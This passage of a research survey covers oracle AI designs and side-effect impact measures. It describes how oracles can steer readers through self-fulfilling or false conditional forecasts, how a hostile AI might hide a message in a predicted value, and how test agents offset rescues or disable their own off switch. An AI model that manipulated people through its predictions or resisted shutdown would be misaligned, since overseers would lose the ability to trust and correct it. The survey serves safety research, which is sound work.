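Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against consulting a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle can predict that people will do this, so its answer will describe a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. If the magazine's backup is an ordinary oracle, it will answer 20 and cause a panic. The first oracle predicts that this will happen after any erasure of its own answer, so it also answers 20. In the 99 per cent of cases without an erasure, the magazine prints that answer and causes the panic directly. The designers wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected price when nobody reads either answer, but they got E(F | E₁). Holtman's oracle has a similar problem if people in the planning model consult a second oracle whenever they see a blank screen.

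Using only counterfactual oracles doesn't necessarily help. Suppose two magazines each publish forecasts from their own counterfactual oracle, with separate 1 per cent erasures, and either forecast can start a panic. If the first oracle expects the second to give an answer below 60, it calculates

E(F | E₁) = 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 90 = 20.7.

The second oracle can reason the same way about the first. Both then answer 20.7, and the price crashes. They could also both answer 90, and the design doesn't determine which happens. A single random draw that erased both answers would solve the problem, but the two magazines and anyone else with an influential oracle would have to cooperate.

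People may also notice an erasure. An investor who expected an answer and got none might delay a purchase or call a broker, and the oracle's prediction would include the effects. If erasures are rare, the world after one could therefore be unrepresentative of ordinary conditions.

Online discussions have raised a more speculative danger. Suppose that after an erasure, but before the automated system records F, somebody builds a powerful and hostile AI. It can work out that in the far more probable case, where no erasure happened, people read the oracle's prediction of F. It could therefore manipulate F so that it encodes a message, such as instructions for building a copy of itself. An accurate oracle would predict this value, and people would read the message. The oracle would need no hostile motive, because it would only be predicting what happens after an erasure.

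This argument requires that somebody would build such an AI within the period the prediction covers, and that the AI would use resources in its own world for the sake of a world where the erasure never happened. A chain of oracles could extend the period, however, if each one predicted what the next would publish. One suggested remedy is to suppose that the messages of every oracle in the period are erased, instead of just one oracle's.

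Short answers, such as a share price of only a few digits, are another defence. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read these answers before the oracle gets its score, so self-fulfilling prophecies are possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. A question about the share price fails this test if the list contains both 20 and 90.

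### Warnings and reassurances

Holtman points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false. A counterfactual oracle can provide these because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If it predicts that a dam will burst, people can read the prediction and repair the dam. An ordinary oracle would lose accuracy if people repaired the dam, so it has a reason to avoid giving a warning that works.

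Reassurances are more dangerous. Imagine that a town asks a counterfactual oracle how many people a coming flood will kill. If the officials get no answer, they will evacuate the town as a precaution and nobody will die, so the oracle answers zero. The officials read this, decide not to evacuate, and people drown. The oracle correctly predicted what would have happened if its answer had been erased, but the officials took the answer as a prediction of what would happen next.

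Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question because it is based on the false assumption that the people asking never learn the answer, which they expect to read. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world." Heitzig also thinks influence is part of an oracle's purpose, since people consult one to act on what they learn.

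The objection is strongest when the reader's response determines the outcome, as in the flood example. It matters less to someone who wants to know what will happen without further action, or whose response will have little effect. The town could also have asked how many people would die if it didn't evacuate.

### Scoring answers that people do read

Social scientists were discussing predictions that change their own outcomes long before anyone proposed AI oracles. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Simon, as well as Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be correct. Machine-learning researchers now call the subject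 performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about.

A prediction is a fixed point if it matches what happens after people read it. In the share example, 20 and 90 are both fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a proper scoring rule does not, in general, lead an oracle to choose a fixed point.

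One of the reactions they simulate is linear. For example, suppose that when an oracle gives an event probability *p*, the true probability becomes

*q* = 0.6 + 0.5 × (*p* − 0.6).

The only fixed point is 60 per cent. Under squared error, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.3 − 0.1*p*.

The expected penalty is lowest when *p* is 1. The oracle will therefore report that the event is certain, even though it can predict that this report makes the true probability only 80 per cent. Its report is wrong by 20 points, but the event has become easier to predict, so the expected penalty falls from 0.24 at the fixed point to 0.20.

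For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly predictions affect outcomes. But the scoring rule that does this is impractical, because it makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead that the system treat the outcome of its last prediction as given and adjust the next prediction to match. In the linear example, predictions starting at 100 per cent would fall to 80, 70 and 65, approaching 60.

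Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half. In the paper's simplified model, distancing always prevents an outbreak, and without distancing an outbreak always happens. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct.

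Perdomo proves that forecasters can still efficiently find predictions that pass demanding tests of calibration, if they can randomize their predictions and learn from repeated trials. In the Covid model, a forecaster could switch at random between predictions just above and just below one half. Outbreaks would then happen about half the time, as predicted, but anyone who rounded the predictions to 50 per cent would learn nothing about when outbreaks would happen. Perdomo also shows that predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

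Boeken and colleagues prefer to ask for a forecast under each possible response, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts remain correct whatever the officials decide. In the share example, the oracle would predict 20 if readers panic and 90 if they don't.

But conditional forecasts give the oracle another way to steer people. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50 per cent chance under one action and a 25 per cent chance under another. If the oracle is honest, they take the first action, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the first action has only a 20 per cent chance, they take the second, and an honest forecast of 25 per cent for that action has an expected squared error of about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because nobody takes the first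 action.

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two oracles and reward each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If one oracle understates the first action's chance as 20 per cent while the other honestly gives 50, the decision-maker still takes the first action. The dishonest oracle has an expected error of 0.34 against the other's 0.25, so it loses 0.09. If both understate the chance, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the honest forecast. Neither oracle gains by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action, because that would improve both scores equally and the subtraction would cancel the improvement.

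Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. The basic proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities. In small experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to steer the decision-maker. Models that had already learned to steer unlearned it faster than when the designers only removed the incentive. A second oracle therefore helps here, although it would spoil a counterfactual oracle's answer.

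Boeken and colleagues also propose subtracting the part of the error that comes from the outcome being hard to predict. If the oracle in the share example answers 90, its expected penalty of 100 comes entirely from the variance of the price. After the subtraction, the answers 20 and 90 both have an expected penalty of zero, so causing the panic no longer lowers the oracle's penalty. To estimate the variance this way, the designers need at least two outcomes for each condition that occurs, but a share has only one price on a given day.

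### Choosing between answers that would all come true

Removing the reward for predictability leaves the oracle indifferent between 20 and 90, although the choice matters to the magazine's readers. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Predictions of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct once published. Under squared error, their expected penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the oracle has no incentive to prefer 10 per cent to 90.

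*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has a separate program, the Scaffold, choose which answer to publish, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The system's Predictor estimates what would happen if something outside it set the published answer to a particular value. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for the consequences of its published answers. If the Scaffold's criteria included avoiding harm, it could choose 90 for the share price. The system doesn't have to hide any answers, and the Scaffold can take account of people reading the answer when it chooses.

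This depends on the Predictor having no hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in 1,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would need to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this. This argument relies on how training probably behaves, and nobody has measured either number for a working system.

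Heitzig worries that a system could learn to exploit any freedom it has in choosing between fixed points, and proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead. Let *f*(*C*) be the result if the oracle reports the set *C*, and let *f*(∅) be the result if it declines to answer. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

In other words, if readers act on the whole set or any part of it, the possible results are exactly the values in the set. Such a set always exists and always includes *f*(∅). For the average share price, *f*(∅) is 90, and reporting 90 also leads to 90, so the smallest such set contains only 90, the same answer that the counterfactual oracle gives.

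The two designs can also disagree. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, where predictions of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if she heard them. If she gets no answer, the probability is 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. In Heitzig's numerical version, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because someone who started at 0.4 and kept revising the prediction to match its effect would end up at 0.1. A variant that includes every fixed point gives the founder a range from 0.10 to 0.90, which covers the optimistic predictions but is much less informative.

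Heitzig's oracle still needs a reference point, since its calculation starts from what would happen if it gave no answer. It also needs to estimate how people would react to many sets it never reports, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this when outcomes are observed only for the published answer. Actually erasing an answer occasionally would at least let the designers measure the starting value.

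## Comparing the world with its start or with a world where the agent never acted

Compensation can go wrong when an agent can shift its own reference point, but an agent cannot shift either of the two simplest baselines for an impact measure. The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began, and it never changes. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had never acted. It changes over time, but the agent's actions don't affect it. Both baselines still create bad incentives, because the agent can reduce its measured impact by making the world more like the baseline.

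In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat the starting-state baseline as an assumption that the world already suits people, and the inaction baseline as an assumption that processes already under way will make it suit them. If the first assumption is false, the agent may stop a change that people wanted, which is interference. If the second is false, the agent may undo the improvement that people asked for, which is a harmful kind of offsetting.

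### A world where the AI stayed off

The idea of comparing with inaction first appeared in the work of Armstrong and Levinstein, as Victoria Krakovna recalled in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. They compare the worlds in which the switch-on signal gets through with those in which the gas blocks it. Since the atoms would be arranged differently in the two cases, they describe each world by millions or billions of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete list of values, the penalty can be

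*R* = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|,

where the maximum is over all possible lists. Suppose the only variable is whether the exchange closes above a certain figure. If the probability is 30 per cent with the AI off and 32 per cent with it on, *R* is 0.02. If the AI took over the economy and made sure of a high figure, *R* would be 0.7. With billions of variables, Armstrong and Levinstein hope, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

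Because *R* compares probabilities, it doesn't penalize the AI for effects that nobody could have predicted. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day, and the voter then decides a very close election. The result matters a lot, but many small things could have changed it, so each candidate's chances were about the same with the AI on or off.

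The choice of variables still matters. Naiff and Goel retell the case of an AI that calculates that its actions will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human would add almost nothing to the total. Krakovna likewise doubted that a measure could be useful without some information about what people value. Her example was a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special.

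A blocked signal also might not keep the baseline world free of a running AI for long, because people whose AI failed to start would probably try again. Armstrong and Levinstein note this problem but don't work out a solution. They suggest sealing the AI in a box where nobody can see whether it is on, so that the penalty covers its decisions and not its existence. The AI might also tamper with the probabilities it uses to calculate *R*, as the delivery robot might with its predictor.

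Krakovna and colleagues use a simpler inaction baseline, in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step.

### Three deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues build two of their deviation measures on reachability. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

R(*x*; *y*) = max E(γ*ᴺ*),

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and the maximum is over its policies. If γ is 0.99, a state that is 8 steps away has a reachability of 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the measure is undiscounted, and any state the agent is certain to be able to reach counts as 1, however long the journey.

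With *s* for the actual state and *b* for the baseline, the three measures are

unreachability: 1 − R(*s*; *b*);

relative reachability: the average over all states *x* of max(R(*b*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0);

attainable utility: the average over a set of reward functions *r* of |V*ᵣ*(*b*) − V*ᵣ*(*s*)|.

V*ᵣ*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* if *r* were its goal. The reward functions needn't resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough in their tests. They suppose this is because an action that damages the agent's ability to pursue one goal usually affects its ability to pursue many others.

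Relative reachability and attainable utility also treat gains differently. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, max(·, 0), which counts only the agent's losses relative to the baseline. Attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which counts gains as well. A designer can combine either difference with either measure.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability with an agent that can break either of two vases. All four possible states are reachable at the start. Once the agent has broken the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both vases intact or the state with only the second one broken, so its undiscounted relative reachability penalty, compared with the start, is 2/4. Breaking the second vase would raise the penalty to 3/4. By contrast, the unreachability penalty is already 1 after the first breakage, so breaking the second vase adds nothing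 to it.

In the box test, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it somewhere the agent can still move it. On both routes, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the starting state, so unreachability is 1 either way and the agent takes the shortest route. The other two measures penalize the corner route more because it makes many more states unreachable.

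The deviation measure alone causes this failure. Changing the baseline doesn't fix it, because nothing in the box test moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same.

### How the experiments worked

Krakovna and colleagues published their paper in 2018 and revised it in 2019, adding the systematic comparison of baselines and deviation measures in small grid worlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and correcting it by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 episodes, and its share of random moves fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

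They scored each agent on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, where 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For every design and test, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. The failures are therefore convincing, since a score of 0 means that none of the eight values helped. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer who could measure the agent against their true wishes would hardly need an impact measure. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

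### Interference: taking away the sushi

In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone.

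With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. To see why, ignore the agent's own position and suppose that the sushi is either there or eaten. At the start, the agent can reach both states. After the customer eats the sushi, the agent can reach only one, so it receives a relative reachability penalty of 1/2 for something it didn't do. It can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi away. With the inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the reference case, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. Every deviation measure performed nearly perfectly with that baseline.

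Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because of a quirk in the test. The agent can push the dish off the belt, but it can never get both the dish and itself back to where they started. The starting state is therefore unreachable, and the penalty is 1 whatever the agent does. Krakovna said in the interview that she would have expected this measure to cause interference too, and called the result an artefact of the small world. In a restaurant where the agent could put everything back, unreachability would presumably give it the same reason to take the sushi.

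Turner and colleagues found interference in a separate test, where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. They measured absolute differences in attainable utility throughout and changed only the baseline. The agent blocked the pallet under the starting-state baseline but not under the inaction baseline, which supports the view that the choice of baseline causes the interference.

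The inaction baseline works less well when the future is uncertain. Krakovna gave the example of a person with a 10 per cent chance of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent should let the person eat if they come, and shouldn't destroy the dish if nobody comes. But a baseline that averages over both cases contains 90 per cent of a dish, so if the person eats the sushi, the agent is penalised for most of the loss and again has a reason to prevent it. The baseline has to describe what would have happened on this occasion, including the person's arrival. The delivery robot had a similar problem when its compensation ignored the traffic news. In a simulation, designers can use the same random numbers for the actual run and the baseline, but Krakovna knew of no satisfactory equivalent in the real world.

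### Offsetting: rescuing a vase and then breaking it

In the vase test, a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for pushing it off. Each episode lasts 20 steps. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent continues to be penalized after the rescue because the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

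MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, a software version of this test, has a layout from which we can calculate the penalties. The room is 7 squares by 7, including the walls. The agent moves down twice, and its second move pushes the vase off the belt. If it had stayed still, the vase would have broken on step 4. After the rescue, the agent needs 8 steps to reach that baseline state: 4 to walk round the vase, 1 to push it back onto the belt and 3 to return to its starting square. The belt breaks the vase in the meantime.

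Suppose the agent can also stand still, the deviation measure is unreachability with γ at 0.99, and β is 10. During the first three steps, the vase in the baseline is still moving along the belt and the agent is in its starting square. The agent can't return to that state, so *d* is 1 at each of these steps. From step 4, an agent that leaves the vase safe is penalized for being 8 steps from the baseline, and *d* is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.077. An agent that puts the vase back gets one step closer to the baseline each time and reaches it on step 10.

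| | Leave the vase safe | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of *d*, steps 1–3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Sum of *d*, steps 4–9 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Sum of *d*, steps 10–20 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Total penalty (β = 10) | 43.1 | 32.1 |
| Reward of 50 minus penalty | 6.9 | 17.9 |

Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent rescues the vase, collects its 50 and then has the vase broken.

Changing β wouldn't help. For every β above zero, the agent does better by putting the vase back than by leaving it safe, and once β exceeds about 15.6 it does better still by never rescuing the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar worry about starting with a very heavy penalty and gradually reducing it until the AI did something useful. They warned that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between.

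With the starting-state baseline, the agent has no reason to break the vase. The belt's starting state is again unreachable, so unreachability is 1 at every step of every plan, and the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. Relative reachability gives the agent a reason to keep the vase intact, because more of the original states then remain within reach. In the experiments, all the measures did well on the vase with this baseline. The baseline protects the vase for the same reason it deprives the customer of sushi, which is that it favors keeping things as they were at the start.

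### When there is nothing to offset

Some deviation measures hide the fault in the inaction baseline. Suppose that the vase is either intact or broken, again ignoring the agent's position, and that the agent needs 7 steps to break it after the rescue. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so the agent could reach only the broken state. After the rescue it can reach both. Its relative reachability penalty at each step is then

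| | Undiscounted | Discounted (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0 | 0.03 |
| Absolute | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The undiscounted truncated measure gives a penalty of zero because the agent can still break the vase at any time, so it has lost nothing. Discounting adds a small penalty because the agent would need some time to break the vase, which is already broken in the baseline. The absolute difference adds a large penalty because the agent has gained access to states with an intact vase.

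The experiments followed this pattern. Relative reachability led to offsetting in every version except the undiscounted truncated one. Unreachability led to it only when discounted. Attainable utility with absolute differences also led to offsetting, while the truncated version sometimes avoided it, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to the learning process not having converged. For a similar reason, they didn't test undiscounted attainable utility.

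The summary post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* concludes from such results that the deviation measure "acts as a filter for the properties of the baseline." However, the undiscounted measure never penalises anything reversible, so it would not penalise an agent for leaving a room in complete disorder if the agent could eventually tidy up.

### Whether the task reward is to blame

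Krakovna later came to think that the vase test partly reflects a fault in its reward. The agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing the vase and loses nothing if the vase breaks afterwards. In the first version of the test, it could put the vase back on the belt and rescue it again for another reward. She fixed this by arranging the room so that a returned vase would stay ahead of the agent.

A reward for keeping the vase intact would remove the incentive to break it. In the layout above, suppose the agent earned 3 for every step the vase was off the belt and unbroken, instead of 50 for the rescue. Leaving it safe would then score 57 − 43.1 = 13.9, and putting it back would score 15 − 32.1 = −17.1.

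Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted that designers could do this for more ambitious tasks. The point of an AI inventing a cure for cancer is that people live longer and go on to do other things. None of that happens in the inaction baseline, so it all counts as impact, and designers would have to protect the good consequences by listing them in the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer. Needing such a long list is a serious weakness, because impact measures are meant to spare designers from having to list many bad consequences.

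Naiff and Goel add that offsetting becomes more dangerous as time passes. An agent may have changed something long ago, perhaps before its designers gave it an impact measure, and people may since have made plans that depend on the change. The inaction baseline still rewards the agent for reversing it. But offsetting isn't always harmful. If an agent opens a door on its way out, people would want it to close the door behind it.

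The strength of the incentive also depends on how often the penalty applies. *All's Well That Ends Well* proposes a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, each step's penalty is for the increase in the agent's distance from the baseline, so earlier penalties cancel if the distance later shrinks. Without discounting, the vase agent would incur a total penalty of 10 × 0.077, or about 0.8, for leaving the vase safe until the end, and none if it had put the vase back. It would still prefer to break the vase, but by 0.8 instead of 11.1, and a modest reward for an intact vase at the end would outweigh that difference.

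Armstrong and Levinstein instead choose the reference case so that it already contains the effect people want. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 shares, and people later announce whether that share did better than all the others. If the AI had stayed off, a random choice would have succeeded one time in 1,000. The designers compare only worlds in which people announce a success. The AI isn't penalized for making success more likely, but it is still penalized for anything that would make its world differ from one in which a random choice happened to succeed.

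They also imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each measures its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so supplying the correct coordinate has almost no measured impact and incurs almost no penalty. When both AIs are on, the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is running.

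### The off switch

The final test, which Turner and colleagues introduced, lets the agent disable its own off switch. If it doesn't, the episode ends before it can reach its goal. The desired behaviour is to leave the switch alone and miss the reward.

Under the inaction baseline, the reference case is a world in which the agent has been shut down. Suppose there are 20 states in which the agent is running and one in which it is off. From the baseline it can reach only the last. If it disables the switch, it can reach the other 20 but can't be shut down. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is then

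truncated: 1/21 ≈ 0.05;

absolute: 21/21 = 1.

The truncated measure hardly registers the change, because the agent has lost one state and gained 20. In the experiments, the agent disabled the switch under truncated relative reachability and truncated attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. It also left the switch alone under unreachability, presumably because disabling it would have prevented a return to the baseline state of being off.

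The baseline and the deviation measure cause this failure together. The agent can do almost nothing in the baseline world, and truncation leaves out everything it gains by escaping that world. Turner and colleagues chose absolute differences for this reason. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes attainable utility with absolute differences, on the grounds that they help avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

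Absolute differences also penalise improvements. An agent that rescues a vase is penalised much as it would be for breaking a vase that would otherwise have survived. *Worrying about the Vase*, a post about a related method, quotes Krakovna as attributing offsetting, which Krakovna calls "overcompensation", to this symmetry. Naiff and Goel describe a further problem. A measure that discourages an agent from gaining abilities may not stop it from building a second agent that gains them instead. A measure that only discourages losses doesn't have this loophole.

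The two research groups got different results for the off switch under the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that no deviation measure led the agent to disable it, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility did, unless λ, their weight on the penalty, was above 1. Tuning may explain the difference, since Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67, whereas Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight, β, that gave the best hidden score. A heavy penalty can also make the agent leave the switch alone only because it has nothing to gain by staying on. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, this happened when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ after the penalty.

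The next table gives the results from Krakovna and colleagues for the cases in which at least one deviation measure failed.

| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting state | Vase, inaction | Off switch, inaction | Box, either baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Leaves it | Puts it back | Leaves it on | Traps the box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves it | Keeps it safe | Leaves it on | Traps the box |
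| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Takes it | Puts it back | Disables it | Avoids the corner |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Takes it | Puts it back | Leaves it on | Avoids the corner |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Takes it | Keeps it safe | Disables it | Avoids the corner |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Takes it | Puts it back | Leaves it on | Avoids the corner |
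| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Takes it | Sometimes puts it back | Disables it | Avoids the corner |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Takes it | Puts it back | Leaves it on | Avoids the corner |

None of these measures passes all four tests with either baseline. Undiscounted truncated relative reachability with the inaction baseline comes close. It ignores gains in reachability, which stops the agent from breaking the vase but also leads it to disable the switch. Penalizing absolute differences instead stops the agent from disabling the switch, but it starts offsetting again.

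The switch results depend on how the test represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern disappears in another small world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. All these worlds are also tiny. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, and the 7-by-7 conveyor room alone has 2,401 states, or about 5.8 million ordered pairs. Attainable utility needs only one set of values for each reward function, so it should be easier to scale. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, which an agent in an open-ended setting can't do fully.

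## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step

The starting-state and inaction baselines both compare the current state with one from which the world may have diverged long ago. The stepwise inaction baseline is updated at every step. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but replaced the latest one with the no-op. Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline partly because people respond to what the agent does and change the world to suit themselves.

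Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an action *a* in state *s* the penalty

Σ |Q*ᵣ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵣ*(*s*, no-op)|,

where the sum runs over a set of auxiliary reward functions *r*. Q*ᵣ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* now and then pursued *r* as well as possible. The agent maximises

task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where the scale is the sum of the values Q*ᵣ*(*s*, no-op). Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, worth 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change these values to 3 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so at a λ of 0.67 the agent loses about 0.27. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

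Because the baseline moves with the agent, the agent pays for each effect once. Suppose an auxiliary function is worth 10 while a vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. At step 4 of 20, the agent rescues the vase just before it would have broken. It can then leave the vase safe or break it at step 7. Leaving out λ and the scale, the total penalties are

| Baseline | Leave the vase safe | Break it at step 7 |
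|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 170 | 30 |
| Stepwise | 10 | 20 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 at every step while the vase stays intact. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives that penalty only once, for the rescue, because afterwards the vase would stay intact even if the agent did nothing. Breaking the vase would add another penalty of 10, so the agent no longer has an incentive to offset the rescue.

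Turner and colleagues tested this design with absolute differences, 30 random auxiliary functions and an agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The design passed all five tests, including the vase, the off switch and the pallet. They expected relative reachability to pass as well with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences, but didn't test that combination.

### Delayed effects

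Comparing single steps can miss delayed harm, as with the vase that the agent left on a moving conveyor belt. Similarly, if an agent drops a vase from a tall building and the deviation measure records only whether the vase is intact, the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

Attainable utility covers effects further in the future, but it can also miss a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, so at their γ of 0.996, running forever has a value of 250. After doing nothing at the first step, an agent pursuing this auxiliary function would still disable the switch at the second. Turner and colleagues therefore calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch at the first step. The penalty would be 250 if the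 comparison were with an agent that keeps doing nothing and is shut down. A version of their agent that learned by trial and error and compared each action with doing nothing at that step left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, which uses a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing for a while. One prediction starts with the action and continues with *k* no-ops. The other consists of *k* + 1 no-ops. For the vase, the first prediction ends with a broken vase and the second with an intact one, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go. For the off switch, the first ends with the agent running and the second with it off, so the penalty is large. The length of the rollouts made no difference in the experiments, as long as the relevant event had time to happen.

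### When harm becomes the default

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it takes the action that causes it. After that, the effect would happen even if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to leave a house and go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the deviation measure counts a broken vase as 5.

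1. The agent opens the door. The rollout from the open door ends with a broken vase, while the rollout from the closed door ends with an intact one. The agent pays 5.
2. The agent is now outside. If it did nothing, the door would stay open and the vase would break, so the new baseline contains a broken vase. The agent can leave the door open without paying anything more.
3. If the agent closes the door instead, it saves the vase but doesn't get its 5 back. Under absolute differences it pays another 5, because the vase is intact and the baseline vase is broken.

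If each action is compared with doing nothing at that step, the agent leaves the door open. Under the inaction baseline it would close the door, because in that baseline it never left the house and the vase is still intact.

The same problem can be much more serious on a road. A car has to drive from A to B, and once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless it brakes. The route has a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose the measure uses absolute differences, counts the pedestrian's death as 100 and ignores the car's position.

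| Baseline | Accelerate at A | Drive through the light | Brake at the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Inaction | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the car is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, whether or not the death ever happens. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so driving on has no penalty. Braking has a penalty of 100 because it changes what would have happened. A truncated measure would not penalize braking, but stopping would still lose time and would not remove the first penalty of 100. The penalty could therefore discourage the car from setting off, but it gives the car no reason to stop once it has. In the inaction baseline, the car never leaves A and the pedestrian lives, so the car has a reason to brake.

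The opposite problem arises when an agent drives a car on a winding road. Doing nothing means holding the wheel still, and a rollout of that policy ends in a crash. Each time the agent steers, it prevents a crash, so the objective penalizes it for a large effect. Krakovna raised this case in the discussion of Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* and called it a general issue with inaction rollouts.

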